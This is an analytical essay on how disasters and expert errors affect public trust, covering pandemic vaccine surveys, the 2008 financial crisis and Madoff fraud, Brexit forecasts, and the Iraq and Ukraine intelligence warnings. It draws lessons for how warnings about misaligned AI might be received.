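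Respondents rated scientists highest on competence. About 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, while 57% thought most were honest and 42% thought they pay attention to other people's views. The American link between politics and distrust does not hold everywhere. In most countries, Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that trust depended on whether people were liberal or conservative, and in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. The researchers suspect that party leaders' attitudes matter more than ideology.

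This survey is good evidence against a worldwide collapse of trust, but it ran only once, so it can't show whether trust had fallen. Trust in a country can be high but falling. In a British survey that Pearson describes, 84% of people had at least some trust in science in 2026, but the share with a lot of trust had dropped from 63% in 2020 to 34%. Sobkowicz (2026) argues in *Below the Surface* that high general trust can hide pockets of distrust, which become visible only when people refuse to follow scientific advice. The paper does not measure how large these pockets are.

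Surveys that ask about scientists in general can also hide large differences in trust between employers. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults in which 63% rated their trust in scientists at 7 or more out of 10. Only 34% had high trust in scientists at private companies, and 42% in government scientists. Much of the evidence about misaligned AI comes from scientists at AI companies, who would start with the lower level of trust given to private-company scientists.

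In Finland, trust held up during the pandemic. In *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024) analyzed five surveys with 5,448 responses between April 2020 and March 2022. Over those two years, more Finns came to see the national health institute's experts as the most reliable on COVID-19, and more trusted official information about vaccines. Trust in university experts on the pandemic fell somewhat, while trust in the health ministry fell early and later recovered.

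Critics accused the institute of reacting too slowly at the start. It changed its advice on masks in 2020, and in March 2021 it suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots. It also disagreed openly with the ministry over restrictions. Trust in the institute rose anyway, which counts against the idea that changing advice or disagreeing in public is enough to discredit experts.

Jallinoja and colleagues offer several explanations, including the high trust that Finns had in science before the pandemic. Another is that the opposition parties at first held back from criticizing the government, and no major party campaigned against vaccination. Supporters of the right-wing populist Finns Party trusted the institute less than other voters did, but the party largely avoided making the pandemic a partisan issue. Evidence from one country isn't enough to tell which of these explanations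 is right. The surveys also did not follow the same individuals, so skeptical people may have stopped answering as the pandemic went on. Still, the contrast with the United States suggests that how politicians behave after a disaster may affect trust as much as the disaster itself does.

### What one source's error does to the others

Experiments can isolate the effect of an expert's mistake by randomly assigning who is exposed to it, whereas surveys cannot easily separate that effect from everything else that happened during a pandemic. *Is trust a zero-sum game?* (Dawson, Bista and Wilson, 2025) reports three such experiments on 2,951 Americans, roughly half Democrats and half Republicans.

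Participants first read short descriptions of a government health authority and two outlets the researchers had invented, a sports blog and a fringe news site that was skeptical of mainstream sources. They then read a story in which one of the three confidently gave false health information and later took it back. The story said the mistake may have harmed Americans' health. A control group read about the Academy Awards instead. Everyone then rated their trust in all three sources on a scale from 1 to 7.

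The authority in the first experiment was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the story was about a chemical in food. The second experiment used the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its real reversal on masks early in the pandemic. In the third, the authority was an unnamed state health department, and the story was again about a chemical in food.

| Health authority | Trust in authority: no error | Trust in authority: its own error | Trust in authority: fringe site's error | Trust in fringe site: no error | Trust in fringe site: authority's error |
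|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 5.10 | 4.71 | 5.07 | 3.24 | 3.15 |
| CDC | 5.08 | 4.74 | 5.00 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| State health department | 5.22 | 3.90 | 4.66 | 4.40 | 4.00 |

In each case, a single error reduced trust in the authority, modestly for the two famous agencies and sharply for the state department. Neither the fringe site nor any of the at least 18 other sources the researchers asked about, from the *Wall Street Journal* to participants' own churches, gained trust as a result.

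Distrust that spreads to innocent sources matters more for the argument about AI. In the third experiment, the fringe site's error lowered trust in the health department by more than half a point, although the department had done nothing wrong. The effect on trust in the FDA and the CDC was too small to distinguish from chance. People already had opinions about those agencies but knew almost nothing about the unnamed department, so a single story could probably change their view of it more. Most organizations that test AI for misalignment resemble the unnamed department, because the public has barely heard of them. However, trust in academic scientists did not fall in any of the three experiments.

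The result also seems to conflict with what happened in Pakistan, where the news about the CIA apparently made the Taliban more credible. But the Taliban had already accused vaccinators of spying. The fringe site in the experiment had not predicted anyone's error, so readers had no reason to trust it more. An AI disaster might therefore raise trust in people who had loudly predicted that kind of disaster, including researchers who had warned about misuse.

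Rival sources did seem to benefit when people thought an institution was political. The more participants thought politics influenced the CDC, the less they trusted it (a correlation of −0.60) and the more they trusted the fringe site (0.43). The third experiment showed the same pattern more weakly. These are correlations, and people may call a source political because they already distrust it. Dawson and colleagues also measured trust only minutes after a single story, so their experiments are much better evidence about first reactions than about the effects of years of hostile commentary.

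### Whether people ignored later health advice

Lower trust matters here only if it changes how people respond to the next warning. People who trusted doctors less were less likely to get vaccinated. In the 2023 surveys by Perlis and his co-authors, 86% of those with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals had had a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 68% of everyone else. For flu vaccine, the figures were 69% and 46%, including some people who only said they intended to get it. The flu result is more interesting because it extends the pattern beyond the disease that had caused the controversy.

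Among people of similar age, income, education and other characteristics, those with a lot of trust had about five times the odds of getting a flu vaccine as those with no trust. If 30% of people with no trust got the vaccine, about 68% of people with a lot of trust would have. Political party explained little of the difference.

The study can partly rule out the possibility that getting vaccinated raises trust, rather than the reverse. Among people who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine in one round, those with a lot of trust had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of getting vaccinated by the next. Trust therefore came before the decision, but something else, such as a generally trusting personality, may have produced both. When the researchers adjusted their 2023 comparison for trust in scientists and trust in other people, the odds ratio for COVID-19 vaccination fell from 4.9 to 1.9, so a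 large part of the link was not specific to doctors.

The vaccinations were also self-reported, and people who trust doctors may be readier to tell a survey that they followed medical advice. Perlis and colleagues mention a review of 47 studies in which trust in doctors was associated with better self-reported health, but not with better results on objective measures. Another problem is that the comparison is between people with more and less trust at about the same time, and those who trust doctors least may always have skipped flu vaccines. To show that the pandemic changed their behavior, a study would need to have followed them since before 2020.

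The wider trends fit the idea that people became less responsive, but they have several possible causes. Pearson reports that people in 52 of 55 countries came to see childhood vaccines as less important during the pandemic. Dawson et al. (2025) attribute the return of measles to reduced vaccination. Parents may have vaccinated less because they distrusted doctors, because clinics had closed, or because they believed false claims online. Some may have been tired of repeated orders, an effect that also occurs with storm warnings.

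American figures since 2025 are especially hard to interpret because official advice has changed. In a 16-country survey published in April 2026, 70% of people believed at least one false or unproven health claim, such as that the risks of childhood vaccines outweigh the benefits. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had promoted many of the claims in the survey. An American parent who now refuses a vaccine may be ignoring the government's doctors or following its health secretary, and a fall in measles vaccination or a weak response to a bird flu warning would not be enough to tell which.

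The study of earlier epidemics comes closer to showing cause, because people don't choose whether an outbreak happens when they are 20. At the highest exposure, parents were about 4 percentage points less likely to say that their children had received a vaccine. The epidemic probably caused this lasting change in behavior, but it is less certain that distrust of scientists was the reason. The regression relates exposure directly to vaccination, which an epidemic could also have affected in other ways, such as by disrupting health services for years.

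The answers about vaccines also bear on the difference between warning and reassuring. By the same calculation, belief that vaccines are safe was about 15 points lower among the most exposed people, while belief that vaccines are important for children was only about 5 points lower. The larger gap was in belief in a reassurance, that vaccines are safe, whereas the claim that they are important is closer to a warning about the disease.

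## Politics and trust after financial crises and a large fraud

The financial crisis of 2008 gives a better idea than epidemics do of what happens when a disaster discredits both an industry and the experts who study it. Bankers helped cause the crisis, and most economists failed to predict it, whereas the doctors and scientists who lost the public's trust after epidemics had not caused them. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, a separate scandal, collapsed in December 2008, and economists have used it to measure how far distrust spread to firms that had done nothing wrong.

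### Elections after a banking crisis

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, compared the results of 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 financial crises. They counted only systemic banking crises, in which bank runs and heavy losses led to bankruptcies, forced mergers or government intervention.

Far-right parties gained the most. Their average share of the vote rose from about 6% in the five years before a crisis to about 10% in the five years after it. When the researchers controlled for economic growth and inflation, the gain was about 30% of the parties' earlier share, so far-right parties with 10% of the vote would typically rise to 13%. Far-left parties gained little or nothing. The far-right category includes populist parties such as the UK Independence Party. Since the Second World War, these populist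 parties have gained more from crises than neo-fascist parties have.

Governing also became harder, although only after the Second World War. In the five years after a crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote was 4.4 percentage points below its usual level of about 50%, and parliament contained about one extra party. To measure how divided a parliament was, Funke and his co-authors calculated the probability that two members picked at random would belong to different parties:

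fractionalization = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Here nᵢ is the number of seats that party i holds and N is the total number of seats. If two parties hold 50 seats each in a parliament of 100, the result is 0.51. If each then loses 10 seats to a new party, the result rises by 0.14 to 0.65. The average increase after postwar crises was about 0.06, a little under half the increase in this example.

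Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, found a similar pattern in a sample of 70 countries, many of them poorer. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' vote share fell by more than 6 percentage points from an average of 56%. This figure includes governments that came to power after the crash, so the fall reflects more than voters punishing the party they blamed. In international surveys, the share of people who placed themselves in the political center also fell after most types of financial crisis. The evidence that parties moved further apart was weaker.

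Most of these effects were temporary. The far-right gain peaked about five years after the crisis and was no longer distinguishable from zero after the eighth year, while the number of parties took about a decade to return to normal. A warning about misaligned AI would reach a divided parliament if it came three years after a comparable shock, but probably not if it came after fifteen. Distrust of scientists after epidemics lasted much longer.

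Votes are only indirect evidence about trust, since someone who has lost a job may abandon the governing party without doubting anyone's honesty. But trust and party support are related to some extent. In a 2025 survey of European countries, Gallup found that supporters of extreme-right parties had the least confidence in institutions.

### Why ordinary recessions do less political damage

Banking crises usually bring recessions, so unemployment alone might explain the election results. To check this, Funke and colleagues compared recessions that came with a banking crisis to ordinary recessions, and to slumps that had no banking crisis but were at least as deep as the average financial recession. The table shows the estimated change in the far-right vote five years after each kind of downturn began. The figures are changes in logarithms multiplied by 100, which are roughly percentage changes.

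| Period | Recession with a banking crisis | Ordinary recession | Deep slump without a banking crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–2014 | 33 | 8 | 12 |
| 1919–1938 | 38 | 22 | 26 |
| 1950–2014 | 36 | 9 | 29 |

After 1950, the far right gained about four times as much from financial recessions as from ordinary ones. Between the world wars, it gained from every kind of downturn, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The contrast between financial crises and deep slumps is less clear than the researchers' summary suggests. Five years after a postwar slump, the estimated gain was almost as large as after a banking crisis, but too uncertain to support any conclusion.

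Support for the government differed more clearly. Two years into a postwar financial recession, the governing parties' vote share had fallen by about 9%. It had hardly changed two years into a deep slump without a banking crisis, and a year later it was about 9% higher than at the start.

*The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), a summary for non-specialists, suggests that voters see a banking crisis as inexcusable because it results from bad policy and favoritism, but excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock. Governments also tend to rescue banks, which voters resent, and creditors and debtors fight over who should bear the losses. The study did not test these explanations.

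Terrorist attacks seem to have the opposite effect from banking crises. Mian and colleagues examined attacks between 1972 and 2009 that killed at least 50 people, and found that governments, if anything, gained support afterward. There were too few such attacks for a firm result, but the contrast fits the idea that blame matters. An AI misuse disaster could resemble either. If terrorists used an AI system to attack a city, people might rally behind their government and its experts. If criminals emptied millions of bank accounts with a product whose maker had ignored complaints, the political reaction would probably be more like the one after 2008.

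### Trust in banks and governments since 2008

Americans' trust in banks fell steeply and has recovered little. In the annual poll by Gallup (2026), the share with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in banks was 49% in 2006, 41% in 2007 and 22% in 2009. It reached a low of 21% in 2012 and was 28% in June 2026. Confidence recovered better after the previous banking scandal. It dropped to 30% in 1991, after hundreds of American savings and loan associations had failed, but was back to 53% by 2004.

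Confidence in banks recovered better in other countries. In the 25 countries that the 2008 crisis hit hardest, the median was 57% before the crisis, 40% in 2009 and 37% in 2012, according to *Global trust in banks rebounds after crisis* (2026). Gallup's *Trust in Banks Recovers Nearly 20 Years After Crisis* (2026) reports that it had reached a new high of 63% by 2025. The United States is an exception. American confidence on this international survey is 62%, down from 76% before the crash, according to EMARKETER's *Trust in banking is an uphill battle, per Gallup*. The figure in the annual American poll is much lower, at 28%, because that poll lets people answer "some", as 44% did in 2026.

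Distrust of banks did not spread to business in general. Americans' confidence in big business was 18% in 2007 and 16% in 2009, a change within the margin of error, and confidence in small business rose from 59% to 67%. Distrust of banks is only weakly partisan. In June 2026, 38% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats had high confidence in banks. For the presidency, the figures were 74% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats.

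An effect of the crisis on trust in government is much harder to find. Confidence in the American presidency doubled from 26% in 2008 to 51% in 2009 because a new president had taken office. Worldwide, the median share of people with confidence in their national government was 50% in 2025, about the same as two decades earlier, according to Fox 5 NY's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands*. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows in Americans' trust in all three branches of their government, but too much has happened since 2008 to blame this on the crash.

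People can trust a bank and still want it supervised. *Banks' reputations kept up this year, but new anxieties linger* (Sanneh, 2026) describes a survey in which American banks had a historically strong reputation, but customers doubted that banks could police themselves while the government was loosening the rules. An AI company might likewise keep its customers after a disaster even though few people accept its word on safety.

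### Economists' warnings before the Brexit vote

The crash embarrassed economists as well as bankers. In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had seen it coming. In a British YouGov poll in February 2017, only 25% of people said they trusted economists to talk about their own field, roughly half the share who trusted weather forecasters. The poll has no matching figure from before 2008, so it can't show how much of this distrust the crash caused.

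Before the June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, economists gave the British public a new warning. The Treasury predicted that a vote to leave would cause a recession within a year and that by 2030 the economy would be about 6% smaller than if Britain stayed. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and most academic economists also expected economic harm. Michael Gove, a leader of the Leave campaign, replied that people had "had enough of experts" from organizations that were consistently wrong. Leave won by 52% to 48%.

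This looks like the sequence that writers on AI risk fear. There is good evidence that Leave voters did not believe the warning. In a poll of more than 12,000 voters on referendum day, commissioned by the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft, 69% of Leave voters thought the decision would make the country at most a bit better or worse off, while 77% of Remain voters thought the wrong choice could be disastrous.

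The evidence that the crash was the reason is much weaker. People who already wanted to leave had a motive to dismiss forecasts of harm, whoever made them. Voters also had reason to distrust the Treasury's forecasts because the minister in charge of it was campaigning for Remain. Many voters might have accepted the forecasts and voted Leave anyway. In the same poll, 49% of Leave voters said their main reason was that Britain should make its own decisions, and 33% said it was control over immigration and the country's borders. The crash may also have affected the vote without discrediting anyone, because the public spending cuts that followed gave poorer voters a grievance against the government.

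Before Scotland's independence referendum in September 2014, the Treasury and many economists warned Scots that independence would be costly, and the side they favored won by 55% to 45%. If the crash had simply destroyed economists' influence, that influence should have been at least as weak in 2014 as in the 2016 Brexit referendum, because the crash was more recent. Scots may have had other reasons to vote No.

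The Brexit warning was also partly wrong. People who dismissed the forecast of an immediate recession were right, because Britain's economy kept growing after the vote. Most economists still think that leaving made the country poorer in the long run, but nobody can observe the economy Britain would have had if it had stayed. Voters do remember that the predicted recession did not happen. AI researchers who attach an early date to a warning risk being remembered for the missed date, even if the rest of the warning is right.

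### The advisers who had nothing to do with Madoff

Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money. Estimates of the losses vary, but a court ordered $17 billion in restitution. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker studied what happened afterward to 3,951 other American investment advisers. They excluded Madoff's own firm and every adviser that had allegedly invested with him, so any lost business they found would come from clients of uninvolved firms.

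Court documents listed Madoff's clients by name and address. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 10,276 names, mostly in the Northeast, southeast Florida and parts of California. They measured each adviser's exposure to the scandal by the number of victims in the same ZIP codes as the adviser's offices and, separately, by the number of victims per 1,000 people in the states where the adviser had at least five clients. The second measure let them compare advisers in the same county whose clients lived in different states.

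The method was again difference-in-differences, here covering 2006 to 2010 without 2008. In simplified form, the regression is:

log(assets managed) = β × (after the fraud × exposure) + adviser effect + place-and-year effect + other controls + error

The place-and-year effect removes anything that affected all the advisers in one area in a given year, such as Florida's housing crash. This matters because the fraud came to light during the financial crisis. Exposed and unexposed advisers had followed similar paths before December 2008. The link between exposure and withdrawals appeared only after the fraud came to light, and not in earlier downturns such as the one after the technology bubble burst in 2000.

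Advisers with victims near their offices lost about 6.7% of their assets relative to other advisers. By the other measure, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced assets by 4.9%. Gurun and his co-authors multiplied each adviser's assets by its exposure and by the estimated effect, then added the results to get a national total of $363 billion. Other versions of the model gave totals between $318 billion and $430 billion. The uncertainty is wider than that, because the standard error of the main estimate implies a range of roughly $80 billion to $640 billion. Even the bottom of that range is several times what the victims lost, so most of the money must have come from people Madoff had not defrauded.

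Some of the withdrawn money went into banks. Deposits rose by about 4% more in ZIP codes with at least one victim than elsewhere, a difference of about $97 billion, or 27% of the estimated withdrawals. It is unknown where the rest went. Banks were a reasonable choice even during a banking crisis because the government insures deposits, which keeps them safe even if the customer distrusts the banker.

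The distrust seems to have spread mainly through personal contact. Deposits rose most in the victims' own ZIP codes and less in areas within ten miles of them, with no measurable effect farther away. Madoff had found many of his clients through Jewish organizations and charities, and advisers lost money mainly in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population. News coverage alone would probably have produced a more even pattern. But as in the Pakistani study, the method cannot detect an effect that was equal everywhere, so national news may have reduced trust further.

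Advisers who managed private funds, as Madoff in effect did, lost more assets than those who mainly served individuals. Advisers who also helped clients with financial planning, which involves regular conversations about their lives and goals, lost less than those who didn't. By the study's estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced an adviser's assets by about 6% without planning services and a little over 1% with them. Among all advisers, the same increase raised the chance of going out of business in 2009 or 2010 by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.7%.

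Madoff could steal his clients' money because his firm held it. Many advisers leave the money with a separate company, which makes theft much harder, but clients did not clearly favor these advisers. Gurun and his co-authors suggest that clients may not have understood why this arrangement mattered. People apparently relied on whether they knew the adviser rather than whether the adviser could steal from them. An institute that tests AI systems may have excellent safeguards against error and bias, but few people will know anyone who works there or be able to judge the safeguards.

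The money had not come back by 2012, when the study's data end. Investors who moved into cash also missed the stock market's recovery, including a 28% return in 2009. Distrust made these investors too cautious. That fits the role of investment advisers, who reassure clients that their money is in good hands. With AI, the fear is that distrust would lead people to dismiss warnings and become too careless.

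Before Madoff's fraud was exposed, too much trust did the harm. From 2000 on, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos gave evidence of the fraud three times to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers. The SEC did not act on the many signs of fraud until Madoff's son turned him in. Markopolos's warnings were correct but failed while Madoff's reputation was at its height, and they might have been more effective if the SEC had trusted Madoff less.

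### Whether the crisis blocked reform

Mian and colleagues tested the expectation that weak governments and divided parliaments pass few reforms, using a database that scores countries' financial rules from 0 to 21, with higher scores for freer markets. Its compilers count a change of 3 points as large and a change of less than 1 point as no reform. In the five years after a crisis, the average change ranged from a fall of 0.13 points for banking crises to a rise of 0.78 points for currency crises. The researchers also found that countries rarely relaxed laws that protect lenders when a borrower goes bankrupt. When countries did relax them, it was often after a severe financial crisis, but fewer than one crisis in ten led to such a change.

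These averages can hide reforms because the scale measures freedom from regulation, so stricter rules in one area can cancel out looser rules in another. After banking crises, governments tightened some controls, including those on credit and on who may open a bank. When the researchers counted large changes in either direction, the results were too uncertain to show whether crises made reform more or less likely. They acknowledge that their evidence is less clear-cut for gridlock than for polarization.

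The database also predates the best-known counterexample. In July 2010, less than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the United States adopted the Dodd-Frank Act, its broadest financial reform since the 1930s. The law created a consumer protection bureau, required large banks to show each year that they could survive a severe recession, and limited how they could speculate with their own money. It also required the SEC to pay rewards to people who report fraud, as Markopolos had tried to do. Banks lobbied against much of the law, but few people believed them when they said strict rules were unnecessary. Some nuclear accidents also led to stricter rules.

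Public anger alone was not enough to pass the law. Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time, and nearly all Republicans voted against it. Four months later the Republicans won the House of Representatives, and Congress entered the kind of deadlock that Mian and his co-authors describe as typical after a crisis. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

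On this evidence, the financial crisis changed which dangers people responded to more than it weakened their response. People took precautions against bankers and advisers, and governments wrote rules for the industry that had failed. The Brexit vote is the only case here in which the public rejected a discredited profession's warning about a different subject, and it has too many other explanations to be strong evidence. This shift in focus could still be a problem for AI. Dodd-Frank dealt with the kind of disaster that had just happened, and Congress had less than two years to pass it before the political opportunity ended. A law passed in anger after an AI-enabled fraud would probably deal with fraud, and lawmakers might be too divided to pass another when evidence of misalignment arrived.

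## From the Iraq weapons claims to the warnings about Ukraine

The forecasts that British voters rejected in 2016 were partly wrong, so they are a poor test of what happens when people reject a true warning. In late 2021 the United States and Britain correctly warned their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but several governments doubted the warning almost until the invasion began on February 24, 2022. The United States and Britain had both gone to war in Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

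The warnings about Ukraine are the closest case to the feared sequence, in which a discredited warner later tells the truth and is not believed. But the American and British governments had lost credibility through their own false alarm about Iraq, whereas most AI researchers would have had no part in a misuse disaster.

### The claims about Iraq and the vote on Syria

Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments said that Iraq had continued its illegal nuclear weapons program and kept stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for them, found no hidden stockpiles. Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) reports that President Bush and Vice President Cheney hinted at further evidence that they could not publish. In Britain, the Chilcot Inquiry later found that Tony Blair's government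 had greatly exaggerated the threat. People therefore had reason to doubt both the intelligence services' competence and the honesty of the politicians who used their work.

The first serious test came ten years later, after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus on August 21, 2013. Prime Minister David Cameron wanted Britain to join American strikes against the Syrian government. To support his case, he published a summary by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. The committee judged that the Syrian government was very probably responsible for the attack. On August 29 the House of Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272, and Britain took no part in any strike.

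Cameron told Parliament that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and he conceded that nobody could be completely certain who had carried out the attack. Ed Miliband, the Labour opposition leader, said that Britain had to learn the lessons of Iraq and wanted United Nations (UN) inspectors to report first. In September the inspectors confirmed that sarin was used in the attack, but their mandate did not let them say who was responsible.

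The vote is still weak evidence that Parliament disbelieved the intelligence. Many opponents accepted that the Syrian government was probably guilty but doubted that missiles would help, or feared that Britain would be drawn into a civil war. Politicians had learned from Iraq that governments overstate intelligence and that wars in the Middle East go badly. An MP who had learned only the second lesson could have believed all of Cameron's summary and still voted against him.

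### What the Americans knew and whom they told

*Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study by Frank Leith Jones (2026), describes the warnings about Ukraine in detail. American analysts noticed a Russian troop build-up in April 2021 and a larger one that autumn. In mid-October, President Biden's advisers showed him evidence from intercepted communications, human sources and satellites. It pointed to a winter attack from several directions, in which Russia would take Kyiv within days and remove Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Russia was also stockpiling munitions and food near its troops, which suggested more than intimidation. British intelligence agreed, but some American officials still thought Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, was bluffing.

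At the end of October, Biden described some of this to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors accepted her evidence. French and German officials asked why Russia would invade and said it had too few troops in place to occupy Ukraine. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a threat, and some worried that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Jones also cites *A War Foretold*, Shaun Walker's 2026 investigation for the Guardian, which reports that some NATO intelligence chiefs dismissed the possibility of an invasion out of hand.

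*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely since Russia's Zapad exercises in September 2021. The French still doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later explained that his services thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The services changed their minds only on the evening before the attack, because of intelligence from allies.

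Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told the director of the CIA that no invasion was coming. He was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

### Zelensky's reasons for doubt

Ukraine had the most to lose from ignoring the warning, but when US Secretary of State Antony Blinken briefed Zelensky in early November, Zelensky found the information too vague. He also reasoned that if the danger were urgent, the Americans would already have sent more advanced weapons. People often judge a warning by whether those giving it act on it, and AI companies invite the same objection when they warn about systems they keep building.

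By January the information was specific. CIA director William Burns flew to Kyiv and told Zelensky that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, northwest of the city, and fly in troops. Zelensky still refused to mobilize the country openly because he thought doing so would frighten the public and give Putin an excuse to attack. According to Gustafson and colleagues, he asked Biden to tone down the American statements because they were causing panic in the markets, and one estimate put the economic cost at more than $15 billion.

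Zelensky said after the invasion that chaos beforehand would have made people flee and left the country easier to conquer, so his public calm is a poor guide to what he believed. But at least some of his circle did misjudge Putin. *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Abdalla, Davies and colleagues, 2022) describes an intelligence adviser who thought until the last day that Putin was bluffing. Zelensky was unpopular and Ukrainian politics was unstable, so the adviser expected Putin to get what he wanted by waiting. Ukrainian officials were also watching for military preparations that they considered essential to any invasion, but Russia invaded without making them.

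Ukraine's military intelligence agency reached a different conclusion from the president. On November 20 its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, predicted an attack in January or February and said that the American estimate was almost the same. His agency had worked with the CIA for years, running joint operations and exchanging raw information, so his officers could compare American claims with their own material. This familiarity seems to have preserved the agency's trust in the Americans, much as it preserved trust among patients who knew their doctors.

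The doubts in Kyiv had military consequences. Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the east, where fighting had continued since 2014, and thought the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. When the invasion began, Russian troops in the north outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1.

### How much of the disbelief came from Iraq

France and Germany opposed the 2003 Iraq war and were among the governments most skeptical of the 2021 warning about Ukraine. Several other governments that opposed the war were less skeptical, so memories of Iraq alone do not explain who believed the warning.

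| Government | Position on the Iraq war | Response to the warning in late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Joined the invasion | Shared the American assessment |
| Baltic states | Supported the war | Accepted it |
| Canada | Refused to take part | Accepted it |
| France | Opposed the war | Doubted it |
| Germany | Opposed the war | Doubted it |
| Italy | Supported the war | Doubted it |
| Ukraine | Sent troops after the invasion | President doubted it; military intelligence largely agreed |

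The governments' own sources of information explain the pattern better. Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes, a group of English-speaking countries that routinely share secret intelligence. Estonia's foreign intelligence service independently concluded that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. This explanation is tentative because there are so few governments to compare.

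Chatham House gives two reasons for the allies' doubts. Their own assessments indicated that Russia would stop short of an invasion, and they would not accept American and British statements without proof. The Iraq weapons claims mainly help explain the second reason. They probably made allies demand proof that they might once have done without, but they did not create the allies' belief that an invasion would be irrational. The allies were right that an invasion would do Russia great harm. American officials estimated by August 2023 that Russia had suffered 300,000 casualties, including 120,000 dead. But the allies wrongly assumed that Putin would weigh that harm as they did.

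US officials had also been wrong more recently, when Kabul fell to the Taliban in August 2021 far sooner than they had predicted. On February 3, 2022, a State Department spokesman said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity as an excuse for war. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked to see the evidence and reminded him of the claims about Iraq's weapons and the assurances about Kabul.

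The false alarm about Iraq was a reason to doubt American officials' warning about Ukraine, but they had underestimated the danger in Kabul, which was a reason to take the warning more seriously. A list of past mistakes, though, makes officials look incompetent in general, so people discount their warnings along with their reassurances. If an AI company had called its products safe before a misuse disaster, people could discount its later warnings in the same way.

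Russia also cited the Iraq claims to cast doubt on the warnings about Ukraine. The United Nations' *Situation along Russian Federation-Ukraine Border Can Only Be Resolved through Diplomacy* records that Russia's ambassador told the Security Council on January 31, 2022, that there was no proof of a planned attack. He recalled that the United States had once brought the Council evidence of Iraqi weapons. His claim was false, but he could support it with something that had really happened, as the Taliban could after the CIA's vaccination campaign.

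He also made an argument unrelated to Iraq, that Ukraine's own president and defense minister saw no threat. China's ambassador also cited Ukraine's position when he called the American claim unfounded, and skeptics inside NATO had made a similar point in November. Zelensky's wish to avoid panic gave other governments a reason to disbelieve the warning, even if he privately took it more seriously than he said.

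### Publishing the evidence

Biden responded to the doubts by having intelligence declassified so that officials could share it publicly. The agencies were reluctant because each disclosure could help Russia find out how they had obtained the information. According to Jones, a team from several departments proposed what to release, and intelligence officials decided which parts they could publish without revealing their sources or methods.

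The first release came on December 3, 2021, when officials gave the *Washington Post* a declassified document with satellite photographs. It described plans for an offensive by as many as 175,000 troops. In January the government said that Russian agents were in position to stage a fake attack on their own side, and named four Ukrainian politicians and officials whom it accused of working for Moscow. Later that month it disclosed that Russia was moving blood supplies and building field hospitals near the border. The announcement about the fake film came in February. Scholars call this tactic "prebuttal", because officials rebut a false story before anyone has told it. Officials also meant the releases to persuade allies and the public that the danger was real.

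Outsiders could check part of the evidence. Private companies such as Maxar sold satellite images of the Russian camps, and residents posted videos of passing tanks. Journalists and independent researchers compared this material with the official statements and published what they found. This gave the American warnings support from people who had no part in the Iraq failure and did not have to rely on the government's word.

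But the images could confirm only the troops and equipment, which France and Germany did not dispute. As Abdalla and colleagues point out, it is much easier to detect an army's capabilities than to judge what its leaders intend. The best evidence of Putin's intentions came from intercepts and human sources, which the agencies would not make public. Outside checks of AI systems could have the same problem, since records show what a system did more clearly than what it was trying to do.

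In private, the Americans gave NATO allies more intelligence than usual over about a month of briefings and telephone calls. They still held back much of the raw material, and the French and German governments remained unconvinced. The two sides agreed to keep their own opinions of the intelligence but start planning in case the Americans were right. Because the skeptical governments prepared for a danger they did not expect, their distrust did less damage than their statements suggest. The compromise was possible because planning cost little. Skeptics would have been much less likely to agree to something expensive, such as immediate sanctions or, in the case of AI, a halt to development.

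### A prediction with a date

At the Security Council on February 17, Blinken addressed the doubts that the Iraq claims had created. He first described the steps of the expected attack: an invented pretext, missiles and bombs, cyberattacks, and an advance on targets that included Kyiv. PBS's *Sec. Blinken gives remarks at the U.N* noted that he did not elaborate on the evidence for the targets. According to the transcript by Rev (2022), he then acknowledged that some people doubted the information because of earlier intelligence failures. He said he had come to prevent a war, and that the United States would gladly accept the criticism if Russia did not invade.

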